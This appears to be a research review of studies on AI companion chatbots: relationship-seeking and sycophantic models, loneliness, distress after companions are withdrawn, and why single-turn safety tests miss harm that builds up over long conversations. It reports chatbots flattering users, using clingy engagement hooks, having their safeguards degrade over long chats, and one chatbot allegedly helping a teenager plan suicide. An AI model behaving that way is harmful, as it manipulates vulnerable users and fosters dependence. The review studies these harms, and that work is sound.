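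Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, varied the manner far more. They used a steering vector, a pattern that researchers add to a model's internal activity to strengthen a trait or subtract to weaken it. They used it to make five versions of Llama 3.1, Meta's open model, ranging from cold and formal to strongly relationship-seeking. The relationship-seeking versions joked, expressed emotions, claimed to have had personal experiences and gradually disclosed more about themselves. In an invented example, a user mentions a bad day at work. The coldest version might list ways to handle a conflict with a manager, while the warmest might reply that it knows the feeling and had been hoping her day would go well.

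The 2,028 participants, a representative sample of UK adults, talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, and 89% completed the trial. The researchers also randomly assigned them to discuss either emotional and personal topics or UK policy. The table compares the relationship-seeking versions with the relationship-avoiding ones on scales from 0 to 100.

| Outcome | Relationship-seeking minus relationship-avoiding | Over the four weeks |
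| --- | --- | --- |
| How engaging the model was | +7.4 | Gap shrank from 11 points to 4 |
| How helpful it was | +0.2 (not significant) | Gap stayed about the same |
| Feeling understood by it | +10.3 | Fell for all versions, faster for relationship-seeking ones |
| Sadness when conversations ended | +6.0 | Rose for all versions, faster for relationship-seeking ones |
| Positive mood after a conversation | +2.5 | Benefit faded |
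| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 | Asked only at the start and end |

The friendlier versions lost some of their appeal while participants became sadder about leaving them. Kirk and colleagues compare this with dependence, in which people keep wanting something they enjoy less and less. But most of the rise in sadness came in the last week, when participants were about to lose daily access, so it may have been a reaction to the ending more than a sign of steadily growing attachment.

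At the end, participants could take extra time to say goodbye to the model, and 44% did. In a separate group of 1,506 people who had talked to it only once, a month earlier, roughly 28% did, based on the published odds ratio of 2.02. The researchers did not randomly assign people to the two groups, so this comparison is weaker than those in the table.

About 23% of participants fitted a pattern that Kirk and colleagues call dependency formation, in which sadness at parting from the AI rose while liking for it fell. Relationship-seeking versions produced more cases (about 25% against 21%), or one extra for every 23 people. When people also discussed emotional topics, the difference grew to one extra case for every 11. The team sorted people by trends over four weeks, not by diagnosis, and with so few weekly ratings of sadness, chance must have put some people in the wrong group.

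Users became most attached to a moderately relationship-seeking version of the AI, and the most relationship-seeking version put them off. The typical model released in 2025 was slightly less relationship-seeking than the version that produced the most attachment. If overinvolvement works in a similar way, users might soon abandon a very clingy companion but stay with a moderately clingy one, which could therefore do more harm over time.

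The trial found no benefit or harm to mental health from making the model relationship-seeking rather than relationship-avoiding. Kirk and colleagues combined standard questions on depression, anxiety and general well-being into one score for emotional health. The difference between the two versions was 0.00 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from −0.05 to 0.05. This is strong evidence that any average effect in the general population over four weeks is tiny. The result for loneliness and social connection was similar, at 0.04 standard deviations (interval −0.02 to 0.10).

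The topic of conversation mattered slightly more than its manner. After a month, people who discussed emotional matters were 0.06 standard deviations worse in emotional health than those who discussed policy. Compared with people who had talked to the model only once, the emotional group was no worse off and the policy group was 0.09 standard deviations better off. That 0.09 estimate is oddly close to the bottom of its published interval, 0.08 to 0.25, so one of the numbers may be a misprint. Kirk and colleagues suggest that confiding in the model did no direct harm but may have taken the place of something more useful.

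### Three weeks of agreement

In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) tested sycophancy by randomly assigning 1,364 US adults to one of three versions of GPT-4o or to no AI. The sycophantic version supported whatever the user thought, the neutral one offered several perspectives without taking sides, and the challenging one questioned the user's views. People in the AI groups had 12 conversations over three weeks. The prompts concerned potentially unwise choices, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, where uncritical support could do the most damage. Dropout was 15.7% in the AI groups and 10% in the group without AI.

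People who used the sycophantic version rated their satisfaction with real-world social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for those who used the neutral version (a difference of 0.20 standard deviations). The sycophantic group did not spend less time with other people. They still preferred to take advice from friends and family, but the preference was 0.37 points smaller than in the neutral group (0.19 standard deviations).

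Ibrahim and colleagues think satisfaction fell because other people seemed less understanding when compared with the sycophantic AI. In the neutral group, participants felt better understood by the people in their lives than by the AI, by 0.56 points. In the sycophantic group, the gap was only 0.13 points, and this narrowing statistically accounted for 41% of the fall in satisfaction. Another possible explanation is that users came away thinking worse of the people they had discussed. The team tested this with 1,099 other participants and found no increase in blame, but the test covered only a single conversation.

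These effects are small, and satisfaction was an exploratory measure. Of the trial's four main outcomes, only the preference for AI advice changed. For example, the sycophantic version did not make people less humble about their opinions or make them feel less understood by others. Its effects were also no larger for people with weaker social networks, which is weak evidence against the idea that isolated users are more vulnerable to flattery.

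The results only partly support the idea that harm builds up. The change in preference for AI advice appeared early and then persisted. Participants did feel more understood by the AI over the three weeks, even though the chatbot kept no memory of earlier conversations. A companion that remembered its user might strengthen that feeling more, but Kirk and colleagues tested memory and found that it mostly made no difference.

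Of the versions tested in these trials, the challenging one came closest to criticism, because it disputed what people thought about their own decisions. People who used the challenging, neutral and sycophantic versions did not differ in emotional well-being. But all three versions had the same instructions on tone, so the challenging one argued without expressing dislike. On the family scales, a calm "Have you considered her side?" would usually not count as a critical comment.

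Many people would choose the version that lowered satisfaction. Ibrahim and colleagues had another 500 people try all three versions without labels, and 54.6% most wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. Those who did tended to say it understood them best, but were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice.

All these participants talked to a chatbot that researchers had chosen for them, which might be unlike talking to their own companion. In *How AI Companionship Develops*, Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025) asked 110 people who already had AI companions to talk to a generic chatbot once a week for four weeks. From the third week, their view of the chatbot moved towards their view of their own companion. This is mildly reassuring about trials that use an unfamiliar chatbot. It also suggests that part of the conversational climate comes from the user, since the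 same chatbot seemed different to people with different companions.

### Do companions relieve loneliness?

People tend to feel less lonely after talking to a companion. De Freitas reviews experiments in which companions gave temporary relief, including in week-long research. The relief was greater than from watching YouTube, keeping a journal or using a task-focused assistant, and similar to the relief from talking to a human stranger. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), which De Freitas co-wrote, proposes that feeling heard matters more than how competently the chatbot handles the conversation.

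The relief from loneliness may not last. UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a randomised trial with 296 students in their first semester at university. Every day for two weeks, they either texted a randomly chosen fellow student, chatted with an AI "friend" that the researchers had designed to be as supportive as possible, or wrote a one-sentence journal entry. Only those who texted a fellow student were less lonely afterwards, and the chatbot did no better than the journal.

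These results are compatible because the studies measured loneliness at different times. Ruo-Ning Li, who led the student trial, told 404 Media that people do feel better if researchers ask them right after a conversation. The human strangers also differed, since a fellow student who texts every day for two weeks may be turning into a friend, which can't happen in a single session. New students are also unusually keen to make friends, so the advantage of human contact might be smaller for people who have settled into a job or a town.

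*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) compared using a companion chatbot with playing word games over 21 days, with 183 participants. The chatbot had no significant effect on social health or relationships. People who saw it as more humanlike reported that it had more influence on their dealings with family and friends. They tended to be the people who most wanted social connection, though they were not lonelier than the others. With so few participants, the study could have missed a small benefit or harm.

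De Freitas cites a longer study with more favourable results. Over six weeks, a wellness-oriented companion improved college students' emotional and general well-being compared with students who did not receive the app. Because the comparison group received nothing, some of the benefit may have come from expecting the app to help or from having a daily routine. The app's purpose may also matter, since a product designed to improve well-being could work better than a general chatbot with a friendly manner.

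The most serious claim of benefit comes from a survey De Freitas cites, in which 3% of Replika users reported that the app had helped prevent them from taking their own lives. Nobody can check what these users would have done without the app, and their reports can't replace a trial. But if even a few of the reports are true, a safety assessment that counted only harms would leave out an important benefit.

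### A year of use

Trials this short can't show what happens over many months. Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for 12 months. They asked whether chatbot use predicted later loneliness, and vice versa.

The results depended on the measure of loneliness. When it was a single question about emotional isolation, increases in social chatbot use predicted increases in loneliness. On a broader and more stable measure of social connection, people who felt less connected went on to use chatbots more, but chatbot use did not significantly predict a loss of connection.

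The difference has at least two possible explanations. A single question may pick up changes in how someone feels before those changes affect their broader sense of having people around. Or it may be noisier and more sensitive to a bad week, in which case the link with chatbot use could be partly due to chance. Folk and Dunn describe their analyses as exploratory and urge caution. All the data were also self-reported, as PsyPost points out.

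Folk told 404 Media that he would not call the pattern a "spiral", because other changes in a person's life could increase both loneliness and chatbot use. A breakup, for example, could do both within a month. He still thinks chatbots may be like "social junk food", pleasant at the time but less nourishing than human relationships.

The other year-long study, *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), surveyed 1,182 users of the companion app Character.AI and surveyed 439 of them again about 12 months later. (This is not the Zhang who collected Replika screenshots.) Among the 331 who still used chatbots, the number who described the relationship in terms of companionship rose from 173 to 217. People who had used chatbots more intensively at the start also used them more for companionship a year later, even after the researchers accounted for their earlier use for companionship.

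Users who engaged more had lower well-being, and the researchers think this is because they spent less time with people. At follow-up, each additional standard deviation in intensity of use was associated with 0.17 standard deviations less time with others in person. Each additional standard deviation of time with others was associated with well-being about 0.14 standard deviations higher. Multiplying the two gives a very small effect: less time with others would account for a drop in well-being of about 0.02 standard deviations.

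The order of events is also uncertain. Engagement at the start of the year had no significant direct association with well-being at the end. The association was indirect, through engagement at follow-up, which Zhang and colleagues measured in the same survey as well-being and time with other people. Someone who became depressed in the tenth month might see fewer friends and talk to a chatbot more, which would produce the same pattern.

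"Intensity" may also mean more than time. *Interaction with AI companions and psychological well-being*, an earlier survey of Character.AI users, measured it with seven questions, only one of which was about how long people chatted each day. Others were about whether people felt out of touch without chatbots and whether they would be sorry if the chatbots were gone. If the follow-up study used the same scale, its results partly reflect attachment, and someone who chats for an hour a day could score higher than a less attached person who chats for three.

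The study lost 62.9% of its participants, mostly because they had left the website through which the researchers recruited them. People who were happier at the start were less likely to return, and so were those who used chatbots more intensively. Zhang and colleagues adjusted for such differences, but could do so only for those they had measured. The study would underestimate the harm if heavy users who got much worse were especially likely to drop out, and overestimate it if heavy users left because they had found other things to do.

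In a 14-day study, 102 people who used role-playing companions reported repeatedly on their feelings during daily life. Conversations could bring short-term emotional relief while masking a longer-term decline. Among users prone to problems such as anxiety and low mood, risky patterns of use were less stable, so it was harder to predict when trouble would come. Fourteen days is a very short time in which to establish a lasting decline, but repeated reports can show the order in which changes tend to happen, which two surveys a year apart mostly can't.

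### When a companion changes or disappears

Companies sometimes change or shut down a companion for everyone at once. Because an individual user's distress doesn't cause these events, researchers can separate cause from effect more easily than in most studies of companions.

Earlier studies looked at single events. *Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) summarises a study of 58 users of Soulmate, an app that closed down. Most found the loss emotionally complex, often described it as a death, and tried to recreate their companion on another platform. In February 2023, Replika removed erotic role-play but left the rest of the app running. Some users felt that their companion had become somebody else, mourned it, and reported worse mental health. Users protested similarly when OpenAI removed access to GPT-4o in August 2025, and some described the model as a friend.

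Do and colleagues compiled 30 changes across 19 platforms, including 11 withdrawals of a service, character or model. For 19 of the changes, they analysed about 7.1 million Reddit posts and comments from communities about the products, from the 90 days before each change and the 14 days after. They used software to estimate how many posts expressed anxiety, stress, suicidal thoughts and other kinds of distress, and used forums about films, mental health and Amazon's Alexa to account for wider shifts in mood.

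After an average change, the odds that a post expressed anxiety rose by 10%, and the odds that it expressed stress rose by 6%. The odds of suicidal expression rose by about 12%, but this estimate is less certain, with a 95% interval from a 1% fall to a 25% rise. Depression and loneliness showed no clear average increase.

When a company removed or severely restricted something that had sustained the relationship, the odds of suicidal expression rose about 46% more than after other changes, and the odds of loneliness about 35% more. Loneliness also rose 49% more when the company offered no practical help, such as a way to export conversations or keep an old model for a while, but this extra loneliness faded over the following days. Advance notice had no clear effect on the immediate response, although Do and colleagues cite an experiment in which a warning reduced people's feelings of loss.

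These figures describe forum posts, and the people posting may change. If contented users stop posting after an unpopular update while upset ones arrive to complain, the share of distressed posts will rise even if nobody's health gets worse. Do and colleagues also included most changes only if there was a documented negative reaction, so their average probably overstates the effect of a typical update.

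Distress at losing a companion shows that it mattered to people, but not whether the relationship was good or bad for them, because people can also miss things that harm them. In the London studies, patients who spent less time with a critical relative relapsed less often, and some of them may still have missed that relative.

The most useful events for this comparison would be those that changed only a companion's tone. Four of the 30 changes altered the underlying model but left the companion available. One was the April 2025 update that made GPT-4o excessively flattering, which OpenAI reversed within days. But Do and colleagues did not estimate the effect of such changes separately, so their results can't isolate the effect of tone.

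### Tone and illness in the same study

No study seems to have measured both a companion's tone over months and a clinical outcome such as relapse. Researchers who controlled the chatbot's tone followed users for four weeks at most, and those who followed users for a year did not rate its tone.

| Study | Length | Chatbot's manner | Closest outcome to illness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fang and colleagues | 28 days | Text or voice, assigned | Loneliness and emotional dependence |
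| Kirk and colleagues | 4 weeks | Cold to relationship-seeking, assigned | Symptoms of depression and anxiety |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | 3 weeks | Agreeable to challenging, assigned | Emotional well-being |
| Folk and Dunn | 12 months | Not rated | Loneliness |
| Zhang and colleagues | About 12 months | Not rated | Well-being |
| Do and colleagues | 14 days after a change | Not rated | Distress in public posts |

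Kirk and colleagues came closest, because they set the AI's conversational manner and asked about symptoms. But they recruited from the general population, and none of the studies in the table set out to recruit people recovering from a psychiatric illness.

The exposure was also much shorter than in family life. Twenty conversations of five to ten minutes add up to 100 to 200 minutes over a month, while Vaughn and Leff's high-contact patients spent more than 35 hours a week with a relative. Someone who talks to a companion for two hours every evening would exceed the trial's total exposure in two days.

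None of these trials has assigned people for weeks to a companion that criticises them or pleads with them not to leave. De Freitas's farewell experiment tested pleading, but only at the end of one 15-minute chat. An ethics committee would have good reason to refuse a trial of sustained hostility, so evidence of its effects may have to come from people's ordinary use.

An average can also hide serious harm to a few people. Suppose the relationship-seeking versions in the trial by Kirk and colleagues had lowered the emotional health of one participant in 25 by one standard deviation and left everyone else unchanged. The average would have fallen by only 0.04 standard deviations, which is within the range consistent with their results.

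## What do single-turn safety tests miss?

A single-turn test scores isolated replies, so it can estimate how often a chatbot makes a serious mistake, but not how months of earlier conversation change what the chatbot says. It could also count mild remarks, but only if its raters look for them.

### Three ways harm can build up

Suppose a companion sends its user 60 replies a day for 180 days, or 10,800 replies. If each reply independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being seriously harmful, the chance that none is seriously harmful is 0.9999 to the power of 10,800, or about 34%. The user therefore has about a 66% chance of receiving at least one seriously harmful reply.

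A single-turn test can estimate a rate this low, but it takes many prompts. With 1,000 prompts, testers would find no failures about 90% of the time. They would need about 30,000 prompts with no failures to be 95% confident that the rate is below one in 10,000, and the prompts would have to resemble what users write. Failures may also cluster. If they came in runs of ten at the same average rate, only about 10% of users would get any, but those users would usually get about ten.

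Mild remarks also add up, but a test that counts only serious failures misses them. If 2% of the companion's replies are slightly clingy, the user receives 216 clingy remarks in six months, a little over one a day. If the test's raters also marked mild remarks, they would find about 20 in the replies to 1,000 prompts, enough to predict that the user would receive between 120 and 310 in six months. Nobody knows how many such remarks it takes to harm someone, or whether they harm most people.

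Earlier conversation can also change later replies. Suppose the companion is clingy in 2% of its replies for the first 30 days, and in 6% once the user has told it many times how much she needs it. She would receive 36 clingy remarks in the first month and 540 in the next five, or 576 in total. A single-turn test starts every conversation afresh, so it would measure a rate of 2%, which gives an estimate of 216 remarks over the same six months. Using more prompts or scoring them better would not correct that estimate.

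| How harm builds up | Invented rate | Over 10,800 replies | What a single-turn test can do |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rare serious failures | 1 in 10,000 | 66% chance of at least one | Estimate the rate, with enough prompts |
| Mild remarks | 2% | 216 remarks | Count them, if its scoring includes mild cases |
| Earlier talk changes later replies | 2% for 30 days, then 6% | 576 remarks | Miss the change and predict 216 |

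None of these sums include changes in the user. Li, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, point out that an answer can seem more credible when a system repeats it, and that a request can become more persuasive once the user trusts the system. The 200th clingy remark might therefore do more harm than the first, or less if the user has stopped paying attention.

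### Mild behaviour in replies to real messages

A single-turn test can check for fairly mild behaviour. For *EUDAIMONIA*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) collected 969 opening messages from people's conversations with ChatGPT, about a third kept verbatim and the rest rewritten by language models. A language model then checked other models' replies against nine rules. Among other things, the rules prohibit flattery, claims to have emotions, offers to replace human relationships, and "engagement hooks" such as "I was waiting for you" and "I'm always here for you".

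Family researchers might rate some of these remarks as overinvolved. But none of the nine rules covers criticism of the user or hostility, so a companion that belittled its user could score well on this test.

The first release, in May 2026, covered 22 models, and the current version covers 26. Grok-4.7 had the lowest violation rate, at 13.8% of 3,147 checks, and Grok-3 had the highest, at 67.3%. The researchers chose messages that were likely to provoke violations, using filters that reduced 1.4 million English conversations to 1,047 candidates. Multiplying these rates by 10,800 therefore wouldn't predict what a user would experience.

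The rates also depend heavily on the rater. Claude Opus 4.6 found engagement hooks in 49% of the replies it checked for them, while GPT-5.4 found them in 79%. The ranking of models barely changed with the rater, so the test is much more reliable for comparing models than for estimating how many hooks a person will encounter.

Huang and colleagues also ran a multi-turn test using 229 real conversations of two to five turns, where a turn is one user message and the reply to it. At each turn, the model under test received the conversation so far, including ChatGPT's original replies, and wrote the next reply. Of the 15 models tested both ways, 13 broke the rules in a larger share of checks in the multi-turn test than in the single-turn test. The table shows six of the 15.

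| Model | Checks violated, opening message | Checks violated, two to five turns |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Grok-4.7 | 13.8% | 20.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 19.2% | 24.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 28.6% | 42.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 30.8% | 64.7% |
| GPT-4o | 39.9% | 37.5% |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 54.7% | 52.2% |

The comparison doesn't show that models behave worse as a conversation goes on, because the researchers picked conversations in which ChatGPT's first reply was clean and a later one broke a rule. A model also failed a check if any of the replies it covered, about 2.4 on average, broke the rule. Grok-4.7 failed 20.1% of the checks, but it would have failed about 30% if every reply had independently had a 13.8% chance of breaking the rule, the rate for its opening replies.

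The results suggest that testing only opening messages can give a misleading picture of a particular model. Claude Opus 4.6 ranked sixth on opening messages but 14th of 16 in the longer conversations, mainly because it flattered users and imitated casual human speech far more often in them. Most models ranked similarly in both, and the correlation between the two rankings was 0.73.

In a smaller experiment, Huang and colleagues continued 270 conversations for three more exchanges, with a language model playing the user. The tested model broke a rule again in 82% of cases where its first reply had broken it, and still broke the rule within three exchanges in 46% of cases where its first reply had followed it. The first reply therefore helps predict later violations, but a test that stops there would miss many of them.

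These failures also clustered in some cases more than chance would predict. After a clean opening, between 26% and 32% of replies broke the rule at each turn. Independent failures at those rates would have affected at least 59% of cases, but only 46% were affected. If failures cluster in the same way over months, the 66% in the earlier example is too high, and the users who get harmful replies get more of them.

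Huang and colleagues acknowledge their benchmark's limits. It covers at most five turns, a twelfth of one day's use in the example above. Because ChatGPT wrote the earlier replies, the benchmark can't measure how a model's own behaviour changes the course of a conversation. The conversations are all in English, and their users may not be typical. A violation marks behaviour that earlier research links to risk, and the researchers do not claim that a single violation harms anyone.

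### Does earlier talk change later replies?

To isolate the effect of earlier conversation on a reply, a researcher has to keep the latest message the same and change only what came before it. *Pole-Anchored Measurement of Relational Positioning* (Chen, 2026) does this with three small open models and scores where each reply places the chatbot in the user's life, from 0 (it points the user towards other people) to 6 (it presents itself as the user's only support). Warmth does not affect the score. A warm reply can score low if it urges the user to message her sister tonight, or high if it tells her that "no one else understands you, just keep talking to me".

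Chen first built two kinds of conversation with each model, one that encouraged dependence and one that kept boundaries. Both then continued with identical neutral messages. At intervals, Chen copied each conversation, added a standard neutral message to the copy, scored the reply and discarded the copy, so the measurement could not influence the rest of the conversation.

Replies to the same message differed by about 60 points between the two histories, on a separate scale from 0 to 100. The gap remained after Chen removed the opening instructions that had set the tone. Waiting did not undo a disturbance in the conversation, but deleting the relevant messages did. A single-turn test of these models would have found neither kind of behaviour, because it would have started with no history.

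However, the effect levelled off after about six turns, even though some conversations ran to 36. If companions behave the same way, most of the change would happen within the first few minutes of a chat, and a test with a suitable six-turn history could detect it without simulating six months of use. In an earlier experiment with shorter conversations, Chen found the models drifted back to a single level, so the result may depend on how a researcher builds the history. Chen also did not test the products people use as companions, many of which are larger and can remember earlier chats.

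The scores were reliable only for replies near the ends of the scale, where human raters' agreement was 0.82 out of 1. Their agreement on replies in the middle was no better than chance. Chen tried giving automated raters the user's previous message, then the whole conversation, but neither made them agree more about the middle replies. Chen suggests that the meaning of these replies depends on the user's circumstances. For example, "I'm here with you" may be harmless for someone with close friends but encourage dependence in someone who has none.

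This is a serious problem for counting mild remarks. In the earlier example, the raters easily identified the 216 clingy replies, but they might disagree about most real ones.

Other researchers have tested chatbots in multi-turn conversations with simulated patients or users. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026) reports that concerning behaviour increased as mental-health conversations went on, although some chatbots recovered after a bad start and others stayed risky. In *The Slow Drift of Support* (2026), about half of the violations were reassurances that sounded too certain, and 12% involved dependence or exclusive language. The paper concludes that a single-turn test cannot show whether a chatbot is safe over many turns.

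That conclusion is probably right, but these designs provide weaker evidence about history than Chen's. The simulated patient usually says more alarming things as the conversation goes on, so a worse reply at turn ten may be a response to a harder message. *SAFE-Teen* (2026) partly solves this problem. It keeps the details of each scenario fixed and varies how openly a simulated teenager talks and how the teenager reacts to refusals and suggestions. It also lists problems that only a longer conversation can reveal, such as a chatbot getting worse after a good start or failing to adjust when the user discloses something new.

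The scoring rule can also make longer conversations look less safe. *CompanionSafe* (2026) uses companion conversations of one, three, five and seven turns, and marks a conversation unsafe if any of the companion's replies is unsafe. If the companion failed at a constant rate of 2% per reply, 2% of one-turn conversations would be marked unsafe and 13% of seven-turn ones, even though its behavior had not changed. The rule also gives the same label to a conversation with one bad reply and a conversation with seven, so a multi-turn test can miss the accumulation of mild remarks, as a single-turn test does.

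The cleanest comparison of single-turn and multi-turn scores concerns ordinary tasks. Huang and colleagues cite research by Philippe Laban and others in which models performed 39% worse on average when a task's instructions arrived over several messages instead of one. This shows that conversation can make a model less capable, but it doesn't show that conversation makes a model more likely to encourage dependence.

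*A Prompt-Masked Pilot for History-Dependent Safety Degradation in Multi-Turn Conversational Agents*, by Liu, Zheng and colleagues, is also somewhat relevant, although it had no single-turn condition. Nine simulated people with unsupported beliefs each had three 12-turn conversations with a model, one with regular prompts to stay grounded, one with a single safety instruction, and one with no intervention. Automated raters scored how far the model endorsed the beliefs in these 27 conversations, on a scale from −1 to 4.

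Regular grounding lowered the score by 0.55 points compared with no intervention (95% interval 0.32 to 0.73), about as much as the single instruction did (a difference of 0.03 points). If an instruction's effect faded over a long conversation, we would expect regular reminders to work better than a single instruction. But nine simulated people are too few to rule out fading, and 12 turns may be too short for it to show.

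### What OpenAI has reported about long conversations

OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025) acknowledges that ChatGPT's safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that parts of the model's safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. In its example, ChatGPT may correctly suggest a hotline when a user first mentions suicidal intent, but after many messages it might give an answer that its safeguards should have prevented.

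OpenAI has since reported improvements. In October 2025, its *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* put the reliability of its latest models at over 95% in a new set of difficult long conversations. In the accompanying graph, which covered conversations of up to 40 turns, the August version of GPT-5 gave fewer desirable responses as conversations grew longer, while the October version was steadier.

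A later update, OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), describes training ChatGPT to notice warning signs that emerge gradually. Safe responses in long conversations improved by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. The company also introduced short "safety summaries", which carry relevant facts from one conversation into another for a limited time. With GPT-5.5 Instant, the default model at the time, safe responses across separate conversations improved by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others.

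These are relative gains, and OpenAI did not publish the starting rates. An improvement of 50% could mean a rise from 20% to 30% or from 60% to 90%. The tests use deliberately difficult cases, so their failure rates would not match those in ordinary conversations. OpenAI also describes GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, as safer than GPT-5.6 Sol when the danger comes from the broader context rather than an explicit request.

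The problem OpenAI described in 2025 is therefore probably smaller in its current models. But the tests of long conversations cover acute dangers, such as suicide and violence. In OpenAI's separate test for emotional reliance, the October 2025 model followed the company's guidelines in 97% of difficult conversations, up from 50% for the previous version of GPT-5. The company did not report whether that result holds as conversations get longer.

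### The clinical argument for following the whole conversation

Some clinicians think testers should assess how a conversation develops and what happens to the person, as well as whether any reply is unsafe. Morrin (2026) argues in *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* that a user can deteriorate without receiving an overtly unsafe reply. The user might sleep less, withdraw from friends, use the chatbot compulsively, or gradually come to think about little else. Morrin compares focusing on harmful outputs to running an alcohol programme that treats only people who already have jaundice.

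Suppose a user talks to an AI companion until two in the morning every night. Each reply is kind and sensible, so a rater who reads them one by one finds nothing wrong. By the third month the user is too tired to see her friends, which leaves her more time for the companion. Most of the harm comes from when and how long she talks, which a single reply doesn't show.

Morrin also points out that a transcript is a poor guide to a person's mental state. Two people can write similar messages even if one is calm and the other is close to a crisis, and some of the patients at highest risk say the least. Longer text-based tests would not solve this. Morrin therefore proposes asking people after a conversation how certain they feel, whether they would consider evidence against their view and how strongly they want to continue. Their sleep and behaviour would then be tracked.

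The argument for this approach rests partly on reports of people who came to serious harm after months of use. Morrin cites a 16-year-old in California who died by suicide in April 2025 after exchanging thousands of messages with ChatGPT about his mental health. The chatbot allegedly eventually helped him plan his death. This case can't establish how much the chatbot contributed, and it involves both kinds of risk. The alleged final replies were acutely dangerous. A test of individual replies should detect that danger, but only if it reproduced enough of the conversation that led to them.

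Ifländer, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues (2026), in *Affective AI Safety*, go further than Morrin and treat long-term harm as different in kind from harm within one conversation. In their view, months of interaction can change what people expect from relationships, and they may not notice because the new expectations feel natural. This is plausible but hard to test. If users can't perceive the harm, researchers can't rely on asking them about it and would need to measure something else, such as changes in their friendships.

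Training may make the blind spot of single-turn tests worse. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) point out in *We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being* that chatbots are trained on ratings people give immediately, whereas regret, or a habit of relying on the chatbot, appears much later and rarely enters the training data. A test that also judges replies immediately can therefore approve a pleasing answer that serves the user badly.

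### The case for short tests

People who want longer tests mostly accept that short ones have advantages. Morrin considers checks of individual replies essential for acute dangers. If a user who has just lost a job asks for a list of tall bridges, one reply is enough to show whether the chatbot recognised the risk. Li and colleagues acknowledge that tests of outputs often have a clear target and a scoring procedure that others can repeat.

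Single-turn tests also take much less computing than long simulations. The single-turn part of EUDAIMONIA needs 969 replies from each model. Simulating one user for six months at 60 replies a day would take 10,800, about 11 times as many, and would describe only that user. A developer can rerun the short test with every new release and compare the results. In a long simulation, one different reply early on can change the rest of the conversation, so two versions of a model may end up answering different messages.

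A short test can sometimes detect a tendency that would cause harm gradually. Chia, Wong and Pan (2026), in *Multi-Trait Subspace Steering to Reveal the Dark Side of Human-AI Interaction*, altered the internal activity of three small models to make them respond harmfully to people in distress. The paper describes cumulative harm as invisible to single-turn tests, but the altered models already did significantly worse on about 2,000 single messages. Because these models were harmful from the first reply, the experiment doesn't show that a short test would detect a model that starts well and changes later.

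Chen and Huang's team both used a compromise between single-turn tests and long conversations. They gave models a conversation history and then scored the replies to a fixed message. This keeps much of the repeatability of a short test while letting earlier conversation affect the reply, but the test's value depends on how well researchers choose the histories. Morrin suggests checking five-turn tests against much longer conversations to see what the short tests miss.

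The strongest reason for caution about long tests is that few researchers have checked their results against harm to people. The multi-turn studies described here score what a model writes, usually with another model as the rater, and a longer transcript does not make that score a better measure of health. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, the relationship-seeking versions claimed personal experiences, which would normally be a violation under EUDAIMONIA, yet they had no detectable average effect on emotional health. A 200-turn test that mainly counted such behaviour could fail a companion that did its users no measurable harm and pass one that regularly kept a user awake until two in the morning.

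## Can simulated users stand in for months of conversation?

A simulated user is a language model instructed to play a person talking to the chatbot being tested. Simulated users let researchers generate a month of conversation without waiting a month or putting anyone at risk. The results can show how a companion behaves, but they are much weaker evidence of how it affects people, because the language model makes up how the simulated person changes.

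The fullest designs have four parts: a persona, a changing state, the companion and an automated rater. In an invented example, the persona is Ellen, who is 34 and recently divorced. Her state includes a score for attachment to the companion, which starts at 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. On the first evening, a model playing Ellen chats with the companion, which tells her it has waited for her all day. A second model reads the conversation and raises her attachment score to 0.6, so the first model plays her as slightly needier the next evening. After 30 evenings, the automated rater reads the record and scores the companion's replies. Those replies are the companion's actual output, but Ellen's attachment grew only because the second model raised the score.

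### Thirty simulated days

In *Long-Term Simulation Exposes Cognitive-Developmental Risks in AI Companions*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) built a framework of this kind called Theater-Stage-Judge. They tested six models set up as companion products for four age groups between 3 and 29. For each of 24 risks, such as failing to encourage a young adult's independence, each model talked with simulated users of low, moderate and high vulnerability. This made 432 trials, each lasting 30 simulated days with up to seven exchanges a day.

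The "Theater" supplies memories and scenes. Each day a model writes three possible scenes, some probing the risk and others showing everyday life, and the software picks one partly at random. The "Stage" simulates the user, whose state is a set of scores, such as separation anxiety and attachment craving. At the end of each day, a language model reads the conversation and moves each score up or down by at most 0.2. Another model turns the new scores into an inner monologue, which guides what the user says next.

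The "Judge" rates the companion each day from 0 (high risk) to 4 (excellent). After a score of 0 or 1, it looks for earlier replies that may have led to the problem and takes a point off the scores for the days those replies were given.

The cap of 0.2 is meant to prevent sudden changes, but a simulated child could still go from almost no separation anxiety (0.1) to nearly the maximum (0.9) in four days. Neither the cap nor the daily changes come from data on real users.

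The main result is the share of trials in which the companion's average score so far was at least as high as its first-day score. By day 30 this share had fallen to between 37.5% for MiniMax-M2.5 and 55.6% for GPT-4o, with little change after day 20. Shen and colleagues conclude that short tests overestimate safety and that a simulation needs about 20 days, or 140 exchanges, to give a stable estimate.

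Some problems seemed to emerge late. The share fell most slowly for the least vulnerable users but ended lowest for them, and it was still falling for teenagers late in the month. Emotional dependence, which is closest to overinvolvement, was one of the companions' weakest areas, but it mostly showed up early, so a fairly short test might catch much of it.

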